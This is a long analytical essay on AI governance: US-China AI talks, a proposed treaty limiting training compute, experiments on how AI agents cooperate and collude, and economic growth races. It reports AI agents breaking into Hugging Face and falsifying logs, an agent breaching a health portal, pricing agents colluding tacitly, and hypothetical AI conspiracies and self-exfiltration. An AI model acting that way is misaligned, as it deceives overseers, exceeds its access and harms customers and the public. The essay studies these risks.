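On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The signatories include the leading American developers and the main supplier of their chips, so nearly all the parties needed for a domestic deal have signed. No Chinese company signed, and none of these measures limits how fast a company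 may develop AI.

The American government and the companies disagree about who should act. Amodei asked for coordination because each company fears slowing down alone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the companies could slow their research whenever they liked, as 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports. He is right that nothing prevents them, but being able to slow down doesn't solve the free-rider problem.

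### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The US government's attitude to talks seems to have changed after AI agents caused trouble that nobody had ordered. In the best-known case, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases as examples of what a warning system between governments might cover.

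Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The talks did not cover American limits on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

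Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, approved the plan in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which each announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it.

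A hotline is useful only if both sides agree when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. These problems are solvable, and both sides benefit if neither mistakes a rogue program for a deliberate attack.

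In a speech in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he made no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 16 November the US government tightened its chip controls again, including on data centres outside China where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

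Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

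The 2026 version is broader but weaker in form. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides would also have to decide what counts as a major action. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation every few seconds is technically involved but has little time to judge each one. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

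The formal exchange due by November was a separate meeting. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese news site udn reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Whether the two sides met on the 27th is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### A draft treaty to stop the race

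In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what a much stronger agreement could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

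The United States and China would have to join first, as the initial members of an executive council that runs the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably reach their level within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to expand to nearly every country.

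The draft's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, the stage at which developers create a model's abilities.

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Under $10^{22}$ | No restriction |

The ban would cover new models on the scale of some that companies had released in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train. People could keep using existing systems.

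Inspectors would enforce this limit mainly by monitoring chips. The coalition would locate existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

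Some arithmetic shows what the 16-chip limit achieves. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, reaching the upper threshold would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times 0.5\times 10^{15}}\approx 1.25\times 10^{8}\text{ seconds}$$

which is about four years. Reaching the lower threshold would take about two weeks, so a small hidden group of chips could break the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban. The limit is weaker against someone who hides many groups. If a hundred of them could work together over the internet without losing speed, they would reach the upper threshold in two weeks, at a cost of about $50 million in chips.

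Better software creates a larger gap. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a training run just under the limit could, after two years, match the performance that now takes eight times as much computing power. The draft therefore also bans some research into AI methods. That ban is much harder to check than a building full of chips, because such research can use hardly any electricity.

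The coalition would first offer holdout states security and access to AI systems for permitted uses. If these offers failed, it could impose economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition could also "suppress other AI development" until that development was no longer a threat. Yudkowsky went further in 2023, writing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. That threat might deter a small country, but making it against a nuclear power would be dangerous.

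Like the Baruch Plan, the draft would require the leading country to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit this, and also that the agreement would sacrifice benefits of better AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that there is some danger of authoritarian rule. To address distrust, they would let the United States and China each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to take the other's word, which Baruch and his Soviet counterpart both feared having to do. They also propose introducing the agreement in stages.

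They also admit that the political will does not yet exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Waiting would also make chips harder to track, because tracking depends on only a few companies making them. Bessent says China is building its own chip industry to replace American products. He thinks it is many years behind, but each new supplier would make a complete count harder.

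### Does visible danger bring agreement?

An optimist could read the events of 2026 as the start of a familiar pattern, in which governments reach agreements soon after a danger becomes clear. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a partial ban on nuclear tests soon followed. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the end of September the United States and China had agreed on an incident channel. If the pattern holds, a worse accident might produce a stronger agreement.

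But danger doesn't reliably lead states to cooperate. Everyone in 1946 knew that atomic bombs were dangerous, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The United States has twice left the Paris Agreement even as climate change has become steadily more visible. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is also a weaker example than it sounds, because governments began negotiating before they knew about the ozone hole and signed before scientists had firmly established its cause. The treaty was cheap to comply with and penalized countries that didn't join, which probably explains more of its success than public alarm does.

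A more pessimistic reading is that states and companies abandon voluntary promises when rivals gain ground. Anthropic's pledge is the clearest AI example, and the American exemption from the minimum tax shows that a strong state can escape even a rule that has penalties. When Trump returned from Shenzhen, he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In another remark on the trip's results, quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who believes that has little reason to accept a rule that might stop him from winning.

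| AI effort | Parties | Cost of complying | Ease of checking | Penalty for leaving | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | One company | Possibly its place in the race | Hard, since the company judged itself | Bad publicity | Weakened after 29 months |
| White House accord | Six companies and the US government | Audits and some management time | Depends on the auditors | None in law | Too early to tell |
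| Incident channel | Two states | Very low | Easy only after an incident becomes public | None | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Human control of military AI | Two states | Possibly speed in war | Very hard | None | A spoken understanding |
| Draft treaty | Two states, then nearly all | Very high | Fairly easy for chips, hard for research | Not settled for members; sanctions or worse for outsiders | A proposal |

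The two readings can both be right, because they concern agreements that require different levels of sacrifice. Frightening events seem to be enough to get rivals talking and to produce promises that hardly slow anyone down. None of the AI agreements so far has required a party to give up a lead, so they provide almost no evidence that fear can make one do so. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. On present evidence, the pessimistic reading is stronger for agreements that require a large sacrifice, though one agreement that halted a large training run on both sides would count heavily against it.

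### Slowing AI and sharing what it earns

An agreement to slow AI could give people time to solve alignment, write tax laws and obtain their own AI advisers, but it would not settle who holds resources once AI does most of the work. If the same few owners were still in charge after a ten-year pause, everyone else would depend on them as much as before. The draft treaty also carries the risk that a council that knows where every large group of AI chips is, and can decide how they are used, could keep most people out of advanced AI as effectively as it prevents dangerous systems.

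Agreeing to slow down also differs from agreeing to share income afterwards. In a slowdown, competitors who don't know who will win give up the same kind of activity, and each gains if the others stop too. Sharing income requires the winners to keep paying people who may have little to offer in return. CFC producers had to switch to other chemicals once, but owners of AI would have to pay tax every year and could keep lobbying against it.

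The OECD countries tried to write a sharing rule of this kind alongside the minimum tax. Most of the minimum tax goes to havens and the countries where companies have their headquarters, and little goes to the countries where their customers live. A second agreement would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit above a 10% margin at companies with revenue above €20 billion. That quarter would have come to about $200 billion a year in total, and the OECD expected taxing it to raise $17–32 billion in extra revenue.

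The negotiators published a treaty text in 2023. Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty needed a minimum number of members to take effect, in this case at least 30 countries that were home to at least 60% of the affected companies. Nearly half of those companies were American, so the treaty could not start without the United States, and it never took effect.

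## Whether AI systems coordinate better than people, and whose side they take

States and companies take years to negotiate agreements, and one unwilling party can block them. AI systems might reach agreements in seconds and keep them, which could help or hurt people, depending on who makes the deals. Christiano's list of ways strategy-stealing could fail includes the possibility that agents with simple, explicit values may find it easier to unite, a point he credited to Wei Dai.

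### Merging two sets of aims

Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each has 50 tonnes of steel and uses 10 of them to guard its stock against the other. If both can write down what they want as a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score, they can build a third system that pursues a weighted sum of their scores:

$$U = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_2$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, reflects how strong each AI was when the two bargained. The two AIs give the new system all their steel. It has no rival to guard against, so it can use 100 tonnes, while they could use only 80.

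The formula doesn't always determine how to divide the steel. If both AIs value every extra tonne equally and $w$ is one half, every division gets the same score, so they need another rule, such as splitting the steel evenly or tossing a coin to decide which aim the new system adopts. If each extra tonne is worth less to them than the one before, an even split scores highest.

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) draws two conclusions from this possibility. First, AI systems that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so Hanson can't rely on them to maintain the laws that protect people's savings. Second, an AI that lets people switch it off or change it probably can't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that allows this in a different way. Keeping people in charge of their AI could therefore stop it from making deals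 that its rivals can make.

People who haven't settled what they want can't write the formula. They can still agree on a procedure for deciding, but each procedure has a drawback. A vote or a lottery over who decides can leave the losers with nothing, and people who dislike risk will refuse the lottery. They could also appoint a trustee to hold their resources until they decide, but the trustee may not return the resources.

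Taylor's guarantee for the majority assumes that each of its 99 groups coordinates as well as the rival does. If the AI loses nothing to internal disputes while each human group wastes half of its resources on them, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 2%. If the human groups waste nine tenths, it rises to about 9%. The damage is much greater if disputes reduce growth every year. With a yearly return of 30%, human groups that lost a fifth of that return to disputes would grow by 24% a year, and the AI would match their combined resources after about 97 years.

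A pension fund is a simple form of the technical solution Christiano hoped for. Its members want the fund to grow but agree on almost nothing else, and each keeps a claim to a share of it. People who want flexible influence could pool their resources in the same way without merging their final aims. This would work well for investment but less well for choices that can't wait, such as whether to go to war, because members who want different futures would disagree about what to do.

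The majority could instead coordinate to stop unaligned systems from merging. But it would have to notice the merger, and two programs that hand their resources to a third might leave little trace. It would also have to act collectively, which people already find hard.

Merging may not be easy for AI systems either. Today's language models can't do it, and they have no written list of aims to combine. Their aims may be inseparable from the rest of what they have learned. Dai's side can answer that systems with separable aims would have an advantage and might displace the others. But if the ability to coordinate improves gradually, people should see partial mergers first and have some time to respond.

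### Would AI systems side with each other or with people?

Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligent systems with different aims would cooperate with each other and leave people out, because people couldn't check the systems' code. Copies of one model would cooperate even more easily. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so replacing one of them with a program that defects gains nothing.

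Those who expect AI systems to unite against people also point to colonial history. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no African state took part. Although the powers distrusted one another, they found it easier to bargain among themselves than with the people whose land they wanted.

But colonial powers also made deals with local groups. Ethiopia bought European rifles and used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. The people of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs in 1521 and received privileges in return, but they then spent three centuries under Spanish rule. Pessimists fear that alliances with AI would end like Tlaxcala's. People might help one AI faction defeat another and then become a burden to the faction they had helped, especially if AI kept getting stronger.

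Optimists reply that AI conspirators would have to trust one another, and that a single defector could expose them all. Suppose 20 AI factions plan to seize everything, and each has an independent 5% chance of informing on the others. The chance that nobody informs is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

If the 20 are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is 95%. So how easily people could break up a conspiracy depends heavily on how similar its members are.

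People could improve those odds by paying informants. Suppose the 20 factions have a 50% chance of success and would share the world equally if they succeeded. Each then expects 2.5% of all resources. An AI that wants as much as possible should accept any certain reward above that. An AI that values each extra resource less as it gains more would accept a smaller reward. If the value it puts on its holdings rises with their square root, 1.25% is enough. Either payment would be larger than the 1% that unaligned AI holds in Christiano's case. People who hope to keep 99% would have to count the payment as a loss, although a much smaller one than losing everything.

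People may also be better at making such promises believable, because courts can enforce their bargains but won't enforce one between conspirators who plan to break the law. Revolutionaries have often turned on one another after winning. Conspirators could avoid relying on promises by making sure that each could still hurt the others afterwards, but that would be hard to arrange in secret, particularly without a government's help.

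The offer might also fail on the human side. A few rich people could pay an informant who wanted only money, but no small group could guarantee that later governments would honor a promise of legal rights or a share of the stars. People would also have to tell a true accusation from a false one. They could if the informant showed them, for example, an attempt to copy an AI out of its company's computers. But if the evidence were a technical argument that only the AI systems understood, rival factions could accuse each other and leave people unable to tell which to believe.

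These arguments mostly concern a world where many powerful systems are unaligned. In Christiano's 99% case, most AI systems work for people, so a conspiracy would have to recruit systems that are trying to do what their owners want. Copying could then help the majority, because copies of an aligned system that serve different owners could trust each other on matters where their owners agree. However, a hidden flaw in one copy would be present in all of them.

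METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had acted together in a single incident. Present systems can therefore coordinate on a large scale, but one incident isn't enough to tell whom more capable systems would side with.

### Sharing costs and resources

Experiments on how well AI agents cooperate have had more mixed results. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are among the smaller models from leading companies. For each of three games, each model wrote 512 strategies meant to benefit the group and 512 meant to benefit the player, and turned them into programs. In a simulation, 512 users each chose a model and whether its strategies should benefit the group or the player, and they tended to copy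 the choices of users who were earning more. Agents couldn't talk, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Here 0% is the worst total the group could get and 100% the best. In the large groups, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games. Part of the reason is the effect Olson described. The common fund doubled each contribution and divided it equally, so contributors got back half of what they put in when the group had four members, but only about 3% when it had 64. Some small groups consisted entirely of cooperators and did well enough for others to copy them.

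AI agents can also cooperate reliably with little regard for whether cooperation is worth it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool. If they fell short, a disaster destroyed all their savings with a probability that the players knew. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 4 units at a 90% risk of disaster and 36 units at a 10% risk. If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 units, so cooperating is worthwhile at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

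Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could help nobody. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half of the human groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, so they coordinated better than people when the risk was high but wasted more when it was low. Three of the models usually answered correctly when the researchers asked which choice earned more on average, but this hardly changed what they did.

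Mixing models could make groups much less reliable. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then stopped. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that included xAI's Grok 4.20 usually succeeded because Grok contributed more than its share, and the other models earned more at its expense. An alliance of different AI systems could also fail because one member stopped contributing, whether the alliance was working for people or against them.

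In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models share a resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups failed to preserve the resource, and that later experiments found no reliable benefit from stronger reasoning. Some capable models failed even when they gave up nothing by coordinating.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

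Sellers would earn more if they all charged high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the rest. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without discussing it. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could do this. Sara Fish and colleagues later found the same in language models, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Nobody had told the models to collude, and small changes in their instructions changed the prices a lot.

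Later experiments tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The agents' owners could give them different planning horizons or different data about past prices.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both planning far ahead | 22% |
| One planning far ahead, one short-sighted | 10% |
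| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

The threat of future punishment does little to deter a short-sighted seller, and a seller that can't see its rivals' past prices can't identify which of them cheated. A difference in model size did not disrupt coordination on high prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

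Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four sellers ran cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in various combinations, with 200 rounds per run. Each seller earned 0.20 a round if all four charged the price that maximized their joint profit. A seller that undercut the others could earn 0.34, while the others' earnings fell to 0.08. Even so, four Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, and four Gemini sellers captured 72%. Four DeepSeek sellers captured 24%, and four GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted too high and drove customers away.

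On average, markets that mixed models were no less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with one seller from each company was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to push prices up, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more from the higher prices by charging slightly less.

The agents in these experiments made money for their owners, as asked, at customers' expense. The experiments show that obedient AI systems at different companies can reach a common policy without a message that an investigator could find, but they don't show AI systems working together against their owners. Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, so owners who profited might also face little legal risk.

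### Contracts and mediators among AI agents

Agents that can make binding deals cooperate much more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games where each player gains by not cooperating with the others. In one of them, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

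A contract can remove the temptation to defect. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve something similar without transferring points. If both players let the mediator choose for them, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Letting the mediator choose is then never worse than defecting.

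| What the agents could use | Share of the gains from full cooperation | After agents switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners with a visible record | 23–32% | Not measured |
| A mediator | 70% | 100% |
| A contract | 80% | 100% |

The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The last column comes from a simulation in which users increasingly choose the models that earn the most. This shift made cooperation almost universal when the agents had contracts, mediators or repeated play, and even rarer when they had none of these.

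Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less when reputation was at stake than when they dealt repeatedly with one partner, whereas an earlier experiment suggested that people give more. This comparison is loose because the games differed and CoopEval had no human players. CoopEval's largest game had only three players. Willis and colleagues studied groups of 64, but their agents couldn't sign contracts. So it is unclear whether AI agents would agree on contracts in groups of 99 or more, where they would be much more tempted to refuse to sign until the others pay.

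The contracts also worked because the experimenters enforced them. Until AI systems can enforce contracts themselves, they would usually have to rely on human courts for binding contracts over money or chips. This gives people some control over which coalitions of AI systems can form.

### AI help for human agreements

The same abilities could help people reach agreements with one another. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining takes little time and money. For example, the neighbours of a noisy factory might pay its owners to close it at night if the quiet was worth more to the neighbours than the lost production was to the owners. In practice they often don't, because they would have to find one another, work out what quiet is worth to each of them, agree on who pays and check that the factory actually closes. Séb Krier, who works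 at Google DeepMind, has proposed that personal AI representatives could do most of this work and so make millions of such deals possible.

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on political questions, the AI drafted a statement for the group, and it revised the draft after members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. But the human mediators weren't professionals, and the groups only had to endorse a statement, not give up money or power.

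AI bargaining on people's behalf has produced less even results. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another. Warm negotiators did well on every main measure, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share of the gains. The same year, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues found that buyers and sellers who used weaker models got worse deals, and that some agents overspent their budgets. If everyone negotiates through AI, those who can afford the best models may gain the most.

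Delegation might still help with shared dangers. Huynh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people reached the target more often when they let artificial agents play a disaster game for them. People who have delegated the decision can't back out in the last round, but a Qwen agent can, so the choice of agent matters.

Tools for checking promises, such as the chip devices that Scher and colleagues want, remain mostly proposals. Another proposed tool is an AI inspector that would read a company's private records, answer one agreed question about them and then delete everything it had seen. This would let rivals check compliance without learning each other's secrets. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, which is difficult if one of them built it. Small-scale trials of such tools would provide little evidence about whether they could withstand a government determined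 to cheat.

### Do these tools help the majority more?

Mediators and contracts can't make a single united AI more united, because it has no internal disputes to settle, but a divided majority could gain a great deal from them. If better tools cut what human groups waste on disputes from half of their resources to a tenth, the AI's share in the earlier example would fall from about 2% to 1.1%.

The tools could also settle questions that people would argue about for years. In the earlier case of 99 holders facing one threat, their AI delegates could draw lots to choose which 11 contribute. Each holder would then have a one in nine chance of giving up about 0.91 units, an average loss of about 0.1 to save a whole unit. Someone would still have to collect from those who lost the draw.

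But a minority can use the same tools to divide the majority. If the holders' contract needs 90 signatures, the minority can block it by paying ten holders 2 units each to refuse. The minority would still gain 79 units, and a self-enforcing contract would make the bribe easier to trust. Delegates who care only about their own owner's gain would accept it. Courts could refuse to enforce such bribes, which is another reason it matters who enforces contracts.

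On balance, tools that help people reach agreements should help the majority more where people control enforcement and most of them want the same protection. Those conditions are better met within a country than between countries. The minority's best response would be to act before the tools are ready, since a united AI can start immediately, while 99 human groups would first have to agree on which mediator to trust.

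## Whether a minority can outgrow or coerce a majority

A minority that moves before the majority has organised could try to outgrow it, attack it or threaten it. Growth would provoke the least resistance, because it need not break any law or treaty. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, published Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* in 2025. The paper examines how far growth could take a single country. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out military intervention.

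### When larger economies grow faster

Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. American output is about eight times Britain's, and if both double every 30 years, the ratio will be the same in a century.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots do all the work. A country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output $Y$. With a constant $k$ and a starting output $Y_0$,

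$$\frac{dY}{dt}=kY^2,\quad\text{which gives}\quad Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

Output in this model becomes infinite after $1/(kY_0)$ years, so a larger economy reaches that point sooner. Real growth would hit physical limits before then, but the gap between a larger and a smaller economy could become enormous first. Suppose two economies that don't trade with each other start with 60 and 40 units.

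| Share of the larger economy's time to infinity that has passed | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Davidson notes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed growth up much. Forethought's *Our research* summarises a further reason for caution from the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that growth can head towards infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. Ord was modelling AI research, but factories also take time to build more factories. Milder acceleration would still favour the larger economy, though its lead would grow more slowly.

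The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks the leading AI country might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

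This mostly favors people who hold 99% of resources. In Davidson's model, an unaligned AI with the other 1% would need a $k$ 99 times as large as theirs just to match their growth rate. Under ordinary exponential growth, any lasting growth-rate advantage would eventually let the AI overtake them, as in the 16-year example. But their 99% share protects them only if they trade with one another, and a majority of them could outgrow the rest in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal holders traded only among themselves, the other 49 would become economically irrelevant.

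### What could hold a leader back

No country makes everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to reinvent the machines that make the most advanced chips. Davidson doesn't think dependence on trade would stop a determined leading country. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It would soon make up the loss if its output doubled every year, and it could also withdraw from trade gradually.

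Davidson takes copying more seriously. Discovering a technology is hard, but a lagging country can hire people who know it, steal it or take apart a robot it has bought. Much of the new technology might also appear outside the leading country from the start. Most of the world's workers and factories are not in the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by, say, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make the country richer. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He thinks the most likely version of this is a group of democracies that extends today's limits on chip exports.

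How long a lead lasts when rivals can copy it also depends on where the lead comes from. Avi Parrack argues in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in AI research but has about nine times as much AI computing power, which is harder to steal. He estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast, so research speed would grow roughly with the square root of computing power. If the same rule held when people had 99 times the computing power of an unaligned AI, they could do research about ten times as fast as the AI, provided they pooled their results. If they were split into 99 equal groups that kept their discoveries secret, each group would be no faster than the AI.

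Some expect copying to matter much less. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader argued that leaks and spying would stop once AI did the research, because no people would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

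An embargo would hurt a small leader most while it still needed imports. But it brings back the free-rider problem, since the leader could offer a very high price to any seller who broke the embargo. Another reader described how a company could use such sellers. It would sell ordinary AI products and spend the cash on materials and labour to build robots that build more robots, so that it no longer needed cash by the time cash became worthless.

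Davidson tried to estimate how quickly one company could come to own more productive physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. He initially thought capital probably wouldn't double that fast soon after AI matched people, and estimated about one doubling a year. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if no one else's capital grew. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because software might improve enormously before the robots arrived.

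Members of a winning bloc also have to worry about one another. Once 51 holders have outgrown the other 49, 26 of them could do the same to the remaining 25, so some might prefer that nobody start forming such blocs. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its own citizens from splitting off, or a bloc with a strong shared ideology.

### Shutting rivals out of space

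A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Suppose it produces 90% of world output only because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others will catch up. But if it has already claimed 90% of the solar system by then, matching its technology won't give the others a larger share.

That would happen even if every country took space resources in proportion to its output. A leader could gain more if arriving early let it keep others out. If the number of machines in space could double 12 times a year, a one-year head start would give their owner 4,096 times as many as a rival just starting.

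SpaceX already dominates access to space. It launches nearly 80% of all payload and makes 94% of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). Forethought suggests that SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity. SpaceX has close to 10,000 satellites in orbit and plans for 42,000, and the Bennett School (2026) warns that it is using up orbits and radio frequencies that competitors need. It has also bought the AI developer xAI, as Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* notes.

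In October 2026 Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought estimated that taking the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon would make a rival's $1 trillion space programme only 5–7% more expensive. Shooting down rockets as they took off would be far more effective at keeping rivals out of space. They estimated that a system of orbiting interceptors would cost $150–390 billion, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years.

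The United States is already planning a similar system for missile defence, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies and aims to demonstrate interceptors by 2028. No such constellation exists yet, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*.

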